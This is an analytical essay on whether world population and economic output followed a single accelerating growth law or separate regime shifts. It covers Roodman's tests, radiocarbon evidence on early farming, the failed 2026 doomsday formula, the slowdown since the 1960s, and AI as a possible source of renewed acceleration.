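Researchers who use similar equations disagree with Nielsen about the industrial era. Yakovenko attributes the change of regime around 1693 to industrialization and fossil fuels, and Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues date a new pattern to the 1680s. Kremer, like Nielsen, objected to theories that treat most of history as stagnation, and he noted that many economic historians emphasized continuity. But he also found signs of a break in 1800. The claim that growth began long before industry therefore has much more support than the claim that industry made no difference.

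### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful additional evidence would be wages or incomes during each plateau. High wages would suggest that disease or war was keeping population below what the land could support, and low wages would suggest that population had reached that limit. England's wage records can be used to distinguish these explanations for the later Middle Ages, but Maddison's income estimates are no help with the ancient plateau because they have no figures between 1 CE and 1000.

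More accurate population figures could reveal the shape of a recovery. Detecting a loop 0.08 percentage points high over a century would require two independent estimates, each accurate to about 3 percent, but HYDE's error range for world population in 1700 is 25 percent. Detecting a loop 0.24 points high would require errors of no more than about 8 percent, and the medieval world data are not that accurate either.

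Testing whether population drives technology requires measuring productivity before and after a population collapse. If a third of all potential inventors died, productivity growth of 1.3 percent a decade would fall to about 0.9 percent. The uncertainty in England's average productivity growth before 1600 is several times larger than that difference.

Radiocarbon dates might show when regional populations rose and fell without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the dates are almost useless for this debate. Christiano was more doubtful, because a society that changes how it lives may leave more or fewer datable remains even if its population stays the same.

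## Reading jumps

On a noisy plot, growth can speed up sharply even if the rule behind it stays the same. In Roodman's series, world output grew by 0.13 percent a year in the seventeenth century and by 0.52 percent a year from 1700 to 1820, although the economy was only 13 percent larger in 1700 than in 1600. The slope between those two points is about 11, far above any fitted exponent. It is this steep partly because China's population collapsed in the seventeenth century, which lowered growth in the first period relative to the second.

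It is more useful to compare growth with a forecast. A growth law with random shocks predicts a range of outcomes for each date, given the level at the previous one. Growth is a jump if it falls near the top of that range, for example at or above the 95th percentile. What counts as a jump therefore depends on how large the law allows shocks to be, and with large enough shocks nothing would count. A regime shift is a lasting change in the law and should produce several high values in a row, whereas a single lucky century raises the level but growth then returns to the old line.

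### Roodman's test of the industrial era

A law fitted to the whole series is a poor test of whether the industrial era was surprising, because the fit already reflects that era. Roodman therefore fitted his model only to the 24 output figures through 1700 and simulated 10,000 paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths.

Roodman then added the 1820 figure to the data, refitted the model and forecast 1870, and did the same for each later date. He reports that the 1870 and 1913 figures were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included some of the faster growth. The last column of the table gives the approximate percentiles implied by his preferred fit to the whole series.

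| Interval | Output growth per year | From population | From income per person | Percentile, fitted to earlier data only | Percentile, fitted to all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.46% | 0.07% | 95th | 65th |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.41% | 0.43% | Above 90th | 74th |
| 1870–1913 | 2.09% | 0.79% | 1.30% | Above 90th | 99th |

With parameters fitted to the whole series, the median forecast for 1820 is about $650 billion, and the actual figure is unremarkable. Only 1913 still counts as a jump. The high value for 1820 therefore means that later growth was hard to predict from growth before 1700, not that growth in the next 120 years was extreme by later standards.

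The table also shows that the first high value had little to do with industry. Population growth accounts for almost nine tenths of output growth between 1700 and 1820. In Kremer's figures, China supplied about 65 million of the 110 million people added to the world between 1700 and 1750, and China was not industrializing. Rising incomes became the larger source of growth only in the nineteenth century.

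### Three high values in a row

If the model is right, the percentiles are independent, so the chance that three particular dates all land above the 90th percentile is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Roodman tested 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, and the chance of at least one run of three such dates among them is about 1 in 90. The 1 in 1,000 figure is arguably fairer, because historians had singled out this period long before he ran the test. The 1820 value alone is much weaker evidence. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman gave it a p-value of about 0.1, counting equally extreme values in either direction.

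Errors in the data could explain part of the run. The upper end of HYDE's range for world population in 1700 is 25 percent above the figure he assumed. If the higher figure is right, output grew only 0.33 percent a year from 1700 to 1820, and the first surprise largely disappears. The later values are harder to explain this way. An overestimate for 1870 would make growth before that date look too fast and growth after it too slow, so independent errors tend to break up runs. A 5 percent error in the 1870 or 1913 figure would also change the growth rate between those years, 2.09 percent a year, by only about 0.1 percentage points.

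One lasting change in the eighteenth century could produce all three surprising values, so they are not evidence of three separate breaks. The model's forecast for 1870 is based on only one interval of faster growth and 23 earlier intervals, so it still mostly reflects the old pattern.

A long run of good luck could also produce them, if shocks persisted from one interval to the next. Roodman's model assumes independent shocks, so the test counts strongly against his law in that form, but less strongly against a single law with persistent shocks. The shocks would have to persist for two centuries, while output grew sevenfold, and that is hard to distinguish from a change in the law itself. Roodman himself concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

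### Farming in the world figures

Nobody can run the same test on the spread of farming, because too few earlier figures exist. Roodman's fitting procedure often failed on the early data and became reliable only around 1500. The whole-series fit is the only one available, and it implies these approximate percentiles:

| Interval | Output growth per year | Percentile, fitted to all data |
|---|---|---|
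| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 8th |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.035% | 82nd |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 0.072% | 99th |
| 3000–2000 BCE | 0.068% | 87th |

By this measure, growth in the fourth millennium BCE was as surprising as growth between 1870 and 1913. Growth was above the model's median in all six intervals from 5000 to 200 BCE, and below it in all nine from 200 BCE to 1000 CE. This pattern also looks like a step to a new, roughly constant growth rate, because the model's predicted rate would then keep rising with the level until it exceeded the actual rate.

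But these early figures may all come from one guess about prehistory. Yakovenko fits his curve to another series, HYDE, and the curve passes through about 23 million people in 5000 BCE, compared with 5 million in Kremer's table. Population on his curve grows by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, eight times Kremer's rate, and no jump follows. World totals therefore cannot show whether farming brought a jump in growth.

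### Population from radiocarbon dates

Garfinkel looked for better evidence in regional studies based on radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists date charcoal, bone and other remains from many sites. Each measurement gives a range of possible calendar years, with a probability for each year. Researchers add up these probabilities for a whole region to produce a curve. If more people leave more hearths and refuse, the curve should rise and fall with the population. Researchers correct the curve because more of the older remains have been lost.

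The curve shows relative population, not the number of people. Relative population is enough to plot growth against level for one region, because multiplying every level by the same number shifts the points sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing the slope.

Garfinkel worked from the graphs and summary figures in these studies and did no statistical analysis of his own. Most of the graphs showed large, concentrated bursts of population growth, which the studies often linked to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many cases, population then stayed flat or declined. Average growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as the usual estimates of world population growth between 1 CE and 1500. If that is typical, growth did not clearly accelerate between early farming and the Middle Ages.

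Other radiocarbon studies have found similar bursts. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Activity there began to rise around 6100 BCE, peaked around 5500 BCE, and declined for about a thousand years. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, note that researchers in several parts of the world have inferred booms and busts after farming arrived, but that researchers do not know whether early farming itself caused them.

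Christiano's doubt about the method, that people who change how they live may leave more remains, is easy to put in numbers. The count of dated remains equals population times the number of remains per person that survive and get dated, so

growth rate of remains = growth rate of population + growth rate of remains per person

If settling down to farm doubled the remains per person over 500 years, the curve would rise by 0.14 percent a year even with no population growth. World population grew by an average of only about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. With only 100 dates in each of two neighboring 500-year periods, chance alone also gives the estimated growth rate between them a typical error of almost 0.03 percentage points.

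*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon curves with the proportion of immature skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which tends to be high when birth rates are high. Both measures showed faster growth after farming arrived, and they were significantly correlated. This is good evidence that the bursts in Europe were not merely a change in what people left behind. It is weaker evidence about the size of the bursts, since two measures can rise together even if one exaggerates the increase.

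Christiano also objected that the supposed turning point differed from one region to the next. In most cases some farming already existed, and the studies did not explain why growth took off when it did. Garfinkel conceded that "intensive agriculture" might in practice mean whatever farming coincided with rapid growth. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*, a study of Kyushu in Japan, largely avoids this problem because plant remains provide a separate date for the first rice farming. Growth changed considerably about 100 years after that date.

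Not every study finds that farming made a lasting difference. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, by Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, found that foragers in Wyoming and Colorado had a long-term growth rate of 0.041 percent a year, about the same as European farmers in the same period, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* (2015). Booms followed by busts could reconcile this with the other studies, because a burst of growth adds little to a long-run average if much of the gain is later lost.

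The result also fits poorly with Kremer's theory. The Americas had no lasting contact with the much more populous Old World, so under the theory ideas should have accumulated more slowly there, making population grow more slowly too. The comparison uses a small sample, one region of North America, but it does not depend on estimates of world population.

Roodman called the radiocarbon research his favorite part of Garfinkel's essay because it suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. But these accelerations came at different dates, since farming reached Kyushu thousands of years after it reached the Mediterranean. A world total could therefore rise fairly smoothly even if growth in every region jumped.

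### The dispute over 1500 to 1950

The same question arises for the industrial era, where the data are much better. Christiano argued that the world economy accelerated gradually after 1500, and that three successive exponentials (for foraging, farming and industry) fit this period "terribly". He added that historians' sense of distinct revolutions is the main reason to consider such a model. If that sense is unreliable, continuous acceleration is the simpler starting point.

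The figures support him against the simplest version of the three-exponential model. In that version, if a farming economy grows 0.05 percent a year and an industrial one grows 3 percent, total growth rises from about 0.35 to 2.7 percent in 150 years. Actual output growth was already 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century, averaged about 2 percent between 1870 and 1913, and reached 4.6 percent only in the 1950s. Hanson had the same problem and needed either a fourth exponential or a more gradual way of combining three.

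Christiano also gave this period more weight than its length alone would justify. World output doubled about eight times between 1500 and 2019, slightly more than in the previous 11,500 years. If the chance of an acceleration depends on how much the economy has grown rather than on how many years have passed, the two periods are about equally informative.

Garfinkel replied that a real transition doesn't have to look like a sum of exponentials, because it would spread unevenly from country to country. A simple example shows that this is correct. Suppose that every economy grows 0.4 percent a year until it industrializes and 3 percent a year afterward. Economies that produced 5 percent of world output in 1700 industrialize in 1780, economies that produced another 35 percent industrialize in 1870, and the rest do not industrialize before 1950.

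| Interval | World growth in the example | Actual world growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.99% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.25% | 2.09% |
| 1913–1950 | 2.67% | 1.77% |

In the example, the world total accelerates gradually even though no single economy does. Only the last interval, which contains two world wars and the Depression, departs far from this pattern. The economic historian Anton Howes similarly argued in the same discussion that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing around 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was agricultural. An abrupt change in one sector or country shows up in the world total only once that sector or country is large.

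But the example has six adjustable numbers (two growth rates, two dates and two shares) chosen to match four growth rates, so the close match is no evidence that the example is true. As Christiano pointed out, a model with more parameters can fit many possible histories, and each particular version of it deserves less initial credence.

The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for comparing models, gives a rough idea of how much a step must improve the fit. With 35 observations, a model with two extra parameters must make the data at least 35 times as probable to justify them. If a model with a step moved Roodman's three surprising values from the 95th and 90th percentiles to the middle of its forecasts, without changing the size of the shocks, it would make them about 20 times as probable. The gain could be larger, since the values for 1870 and 1913 were somewhere above the 90th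 percentile. The three surprises therefore come close to justifying a step, but do not clearly do so by themselves.

Garfinkel's second reason to expect a transition was that many economic and social conditions, in his view, changed over the same few centuries. Before industrialization, economies depended on farming and on energy from plants, animals, wind and water. Transport was slow, most people were poor and uneducated, and modern financial and political institutions did not exist. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely unless something made them change together. If seven independent changes happened at random times within four centuries, they would come about fifty years apart on average, and growth would rise in many small steps.

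Garfinkel replied that the changes were linked. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labor-saving machines profitable in a country with cheap coal. Developing those machines then encouraged organized research. This plausibly explains why the changes would cluster, but in Allen's account they also follow one another. Trade expanded from the sixteenth century, while Garfinkel acknowledged that coal hardly mattered for growth before the nineteenth. The causes changed together on the scale of ten thousand years, but not within a single century. World output rose tenfold between 1500 and 1913, so even a linked transition would cover a long stretch of the plot and look much like continuous acceleration.

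Differences between countries support Garfinkel's case more strongly. By his account, China had about thirty times as many people as Britain at the time of the industrial revolution and was similarly advanced, yet made almost no technological progress. He cited estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. If growth depended mainly on the number of potential inventors, the breakthrough would have been more likely in China than in Britain.

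Christiano regarded the place where industrialization began as noise. A growth law for the world does not predict which country will lead, and he thought China might have industrialized within a few more centuries. Early modern Europe's growth also had a precedent. Europe's population rose by 50 or 60 percent between 1500 and 1700, but China's had roughly doubled between 1000 and 1200 before falling. The modern acceleration differs in that it continued, and population size alone does not explain why.

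Their views ended closer together than they began. Garfinkel wrote that, given the poor data, he considered a transition at least comparably plausible to noisy hyperbolic growth, but not much more plausible. Christiano said that if conditions before the tipping point had already produced a great acceleration, he mostly wanted to forecast that acceleration.

### Yakovenko's two regimes

Yakovenko's 2025 analysis combines the two readings. In his account, world population grew almost exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then accelerated gradually until about 1700, and then followed a much steeper hyperbola until about 2000. A single equation, with a constant term and one proportional to population, describes the first two stages, so the change from nearly exponential to clearly accelerating growth requires no jump. The proportional term overtakes the constant only in 1191.

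He derives the equation from a feedback between population and what he calls fitness, which includes knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Fitness sets the growth rate of population, and population sets the growth rate of fitness:

growth rate of population = fitness / C₁

growth rate of fitness = population / C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants. Together, the equations imply that each additional person adds the same amount to fitness. The population growth rate therefore rises linearly with population, as in Kremer's regression.

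Around 1693 the constants in the equation change, making growth about four times faster at the same population. Under the old constants, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today instead of 8 billion. The feedback Kremer described operates within each period, but most of the modern increase comes from the change in constants, which nothing in the equations produces. Yakovenko fits the two periods separately, with three parameters each, and has no model of random shocks that could be used to judge how surprising the break was.

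The date is also less exact than it looks, because it is where two fitted curves cross and the HYDE figures before 1700 are a century apart.

Yakovenko's main evidence for attributing the break to industry and fossil fuels is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million per additional billion people. That relation implies a rise of only about 5 parts per million during the eighteenth century, whereas the level had varied naturally by about 35 over the previous ten thousand years. The data therefore cannot show that fossil fuels were driving growth as early as 1700, and Garfinkel's point about coal is evidence that they were not.

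Contact between the Old World and the Americas fits the date better, but it could not have raised growth mainly by adding inventors. Almost everyone already lived in the Old World, so contact added little to the number of people who could share ideas. New crops and wider trade could have raised growth much more, especially in China. If they did, the first part of Yakovenko's break happened because the land could feed more people, and the industrial part came a century or more later.

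## Reading the slowdown since the 1960s

Since the 1960s, the points for world population have moved down the plot as well as to the right. Roodman puts the peak in population growth in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) uses United Nations (UN) estimates that put it in 1963, at just over 2 percent. The world then had between 3.2 and 3.6 billion people. *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026), based on the UN's 2024 projections, gives a population of 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83 percent for the year. At that population, Kremer's fitted line implies growth of 4.3 percent.

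The local slope between the 1960s and 2026 is about −0.9. A slope of −1 would mean that the world adds the same number of people every year, because that number is the level times the growth rate. In Kremer's figures, the world added 67 million people a year in the 1960s and 88 million a year in the 1980s. It added 69 million in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Population growth over these six decades has therefore been closer to a straight line than to an exponential or a hyperbola.

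In the UN projections, growth falls to 0.5 percent by 2046, when the population would be about 9.5 billion. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, when the growth rate would reach zero.

### What became of the 2026 date

On 13 November 2026, the date in von Foerster's 1960 paper, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The table compares the paper's formula with UN figures for the middle of each year.

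| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth per year since previous row, formula | Growth per year since previous row, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 1.93% | 1.86% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 2.40% | 1.81% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 | 12.6% | 1.23% |

The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the forecasts looked remarkably accurate until about 1993, when population began to fall behind them. Shendruk, in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), also says the formula held until the 1990s.

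The formula's population totals stayed close to the actual ones into the 1990s, partly because two errors cancelled out. The formula started about 7 percent too low in 1960, but its growth rate was already too high in the 1970s, so it caught up with the actual population in 1993. By then it required growth of 3 percent a year, about twice the actual rate. The failure therefore showed in growth rates well over a decade before it showed in population totals.

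The paper's error range runs to spring 2032, so the date alone does not yet rule out its prediction. But a population 5.5 years from the singularity would be growing by 18 percent a year.

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that Javier Birchenall's retrospective in *Science*, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", covers the model's originality, early successes and eventual failure.

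Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, thinks Birchenall missed its irony. In Rocha's view, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and his larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt. If Rocha is right, the slowdown supports that point even though it refutes the paper's curve. The failed date is also limited evidence about earlier history, since a rule that broke down at 4 billion people could still have held at 400 million.

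### World output

Output growth has slowed less. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated it at 3.4 percent for 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). The Australian Industry Group (2026) reports that in July 2026 the IMF forecast 3.0 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, with conflict in the Middle East slowing growth and demand for AI partly offsetting this.

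For comparison, Roodman's straight line for GWP, plotted against years before 2047, reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those two values determine the rest of the line. The figure of $90 trillion for 2026 assumes growth of about 3 percent a year since 2019.

| Period | GWP at start (1990 prices) | Actual growth per year | Growth per year on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
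| 1960–1970 | $8.4 trillion | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1970–2000 | $13.7 trillion | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 2000–2019 | $37 trillion | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 2026 | About $90 trillion | 3.0% (forecast) | 8.5% |

GWP grew much faster than the line in the 1960s and has grown more slowly than it since 2000. In 2019, GWP was still close to the line, at $74 trillion against $79 trillion, but the line was rising by 6.4 percent a year, nearly twice as fast as GWP. Population was in much the same position in 1993.

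Roodman's test for surprising values also detects the slowdown. Each of the four GWP figures since 1990 is low compared with the model's forecast from earlier data, and he concludes that recent growth has been slower and steadier than he would expect from the earlier data.

### Fewer children, a new mode or a pause

Kremer attributes the slowdown to people having fewer children once they are rich enough. In his fuller model, rising income speeds up population growth in poor societies but slows it in rich ones, where the feedback from output to population therefore breaks down.

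Population could not have followed a hyperbola for much longer in any case. If every woman had six children who survived to adulthood, and generations were 28 years apart, population would triple each generation, which is growth of 3.9 percent a year. Kremer's line passes that rate at about 7.5 billion people.

Lower fertility explains the population points well, but it doesn't fully explain the output points. In the simplest version of Kremer's theory, technology improves in proportion to the number of people, even if that number has stopped accelerating. Population has grown 2.7-fold since 1960, so income per person should be growing much faster than it was then. But it grew about 2.9 percent a year in the 1960s and 2.6 percent in 2025. New ideas must also have become harder to find, or something else must have offset the larger number of inventors. Roodman mentions the rising cost of keeping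 up with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips.

If ideas get harder to find, a population that stops growing will improve its technology by a smaller percentage each year. Output growth should then slow gradually over the coming decades.

A second possibility is that the world has settled into a growth mode with its own constant rate. Since 1970, world output has grown by an average of 3 to 4 percent a year, while its level has risen more than sixfold. On the plot, these data form the flat band that a growth mode should produce.

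However, Hanson's fitted modes do not describe this band very well. His preferred version has growth reaching about 5.5 percent by 2020 and continuing toward 11 percent, while his plain sum of exponentials gives about 4.6 percent. His data appear to include De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, which accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of each figure. Without that allowance, the preferred version is still well above the actual rate, and the plain sum is moderately above it.

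The steadiness may also be partly a coincidence. Roodman points out that poorer countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, which adds to world growth but cannot continue indefinitely. If catch-up has been offsetting a slowdown among the leading economies, the flat band will eventually turn downward.

The third explanation is that the slowdown is temporary. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he thinks this one may be different. Part of the fall since the 1960s may also be a return from an unusually fast postwar boom, when growth was more than twice the rate on his line.

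The present slowdown looks different on the plot from the medieval one. Between 1200 and 1400, population stood still, so the low points were all at nearly the same level. Since 1970, output has doubled 2.7 times. With Roodman's preferred exponent of 0.55, the growth rate should have nearly tripled over that range, but it has not risen at all. A temporary disturbance could explain this only if it had lasted through all that growth and become stronger as the economy grew.

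### What the next points should show

The three explanations imply different growth rates by the time GWP has doubled again, to about $180 trillion.

| Explanation | Population growth by then | Output growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer children, and ideas harder to find | About 0.5% and falling | Below 3% and falling |
| New growth mode | No specific prediction | Still 3 to 3.5% |
| Temporary deviation from Roodman's law | No specific prediction | About 10% |

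A return to Roodman's law would be easy to recognize. Growth would rise to almost 7 percent at the present level of output, and output would next double in about eight years, instead of the 22 or so it will take at current rates.

Distinguishing the first two explanations will take much longer. Population growth is projected to fall by only about 0.3 percentage points by 2046, and the IMF's figures for 2025, 2026 and 2027 differ by up to 0.4 points. Averaging over a decade or more would reduce that noise. Growth in income per person would also help, because it would stay the same if output growth fell only because population growth slowed.

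### The 2047 projection

Starting from GWP in 2019, Roodman's preferred fit gives a median date of 2047 for the singularity, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never explodes. These figures hold only if the equation is right, and Roodman regards infinite output as impossible. He had hoped that adding random shocks to the model would remove this paradox, but it did not.

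The date also rests on the assumption in Roodman's model that future growth depends on the current level and not on recent growth rates. The forecast therefore has growth jump to about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, after two decades at 3.6 percent.

That did not happen, so the predicted date moves later. A curve restarted from $90 trillion in 2026 reaches infinity in about 2052, and each further year of 3 percent growth postpones the singularity by more than six months. The same method, applied to von Foerster's formula with a population of 8.3 billion, puts the singularity in about 2049. That date is not credible while population growth is falling, and the output date has a similar weakness. The range of 16 years assumes that the growth rule stays the same, and the 1960 forecast failed because the rule changed.

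### Forecasting another acceleration

Growth could accelerate again even if it doesn't follow a single curve, since it has stepped up before in Garfinkel's and Hanson's accounts. Hanson thought it hard to rule out a dramatic change within the next century if the next transition resembled earlier ones. He also considered a much slower new mode, in which output doubled every two years. Even if that mode lasted twenty doublings, more than any earlier one, it would end after forty years.

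Cold Takes treats this as a reasonable best guess but acknowledges that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. The timing and size of the next transition are very uncertain because there are only two earlier ones to learn from.

Roodman and *Cold Takes* both see AI as a possible cause of faster growth, based on an argument from growth theory. When fertility fell, extra output stopped leading to more people. But if machines could do research and produce goods, extra output could buy more machines, which would generate more ideas and more output. According to *Cold Takes*, most growth models imply explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and production. Roodman also considers the possibility that AI or environmental damage causes a collapse.

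The plot cannot show whether this will happen, because every point up to 2026 is compatible with both a successful AI transition and a permanent slowdown. The points come from economies in which people did the research, so they don't show how well machines could replace human researchers. They also don't show how quickly ideas would become harder to find, or when energy and materials would limit production.

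The plot is more useful for countering the common argument that forecasts of much faster growth need exceptionally strong evidence because growth has always been constant. Growth has sped up over history, whether it followed an accelerating curve or a series of separate modes. *Cold Takes* accepts that its case would be somewhat weaker if history consisted only of separate modes, because past growth would then be weaker evidence for the theory of a self-reinforcing loop. The forecast would depend more on evidence about AI itself.
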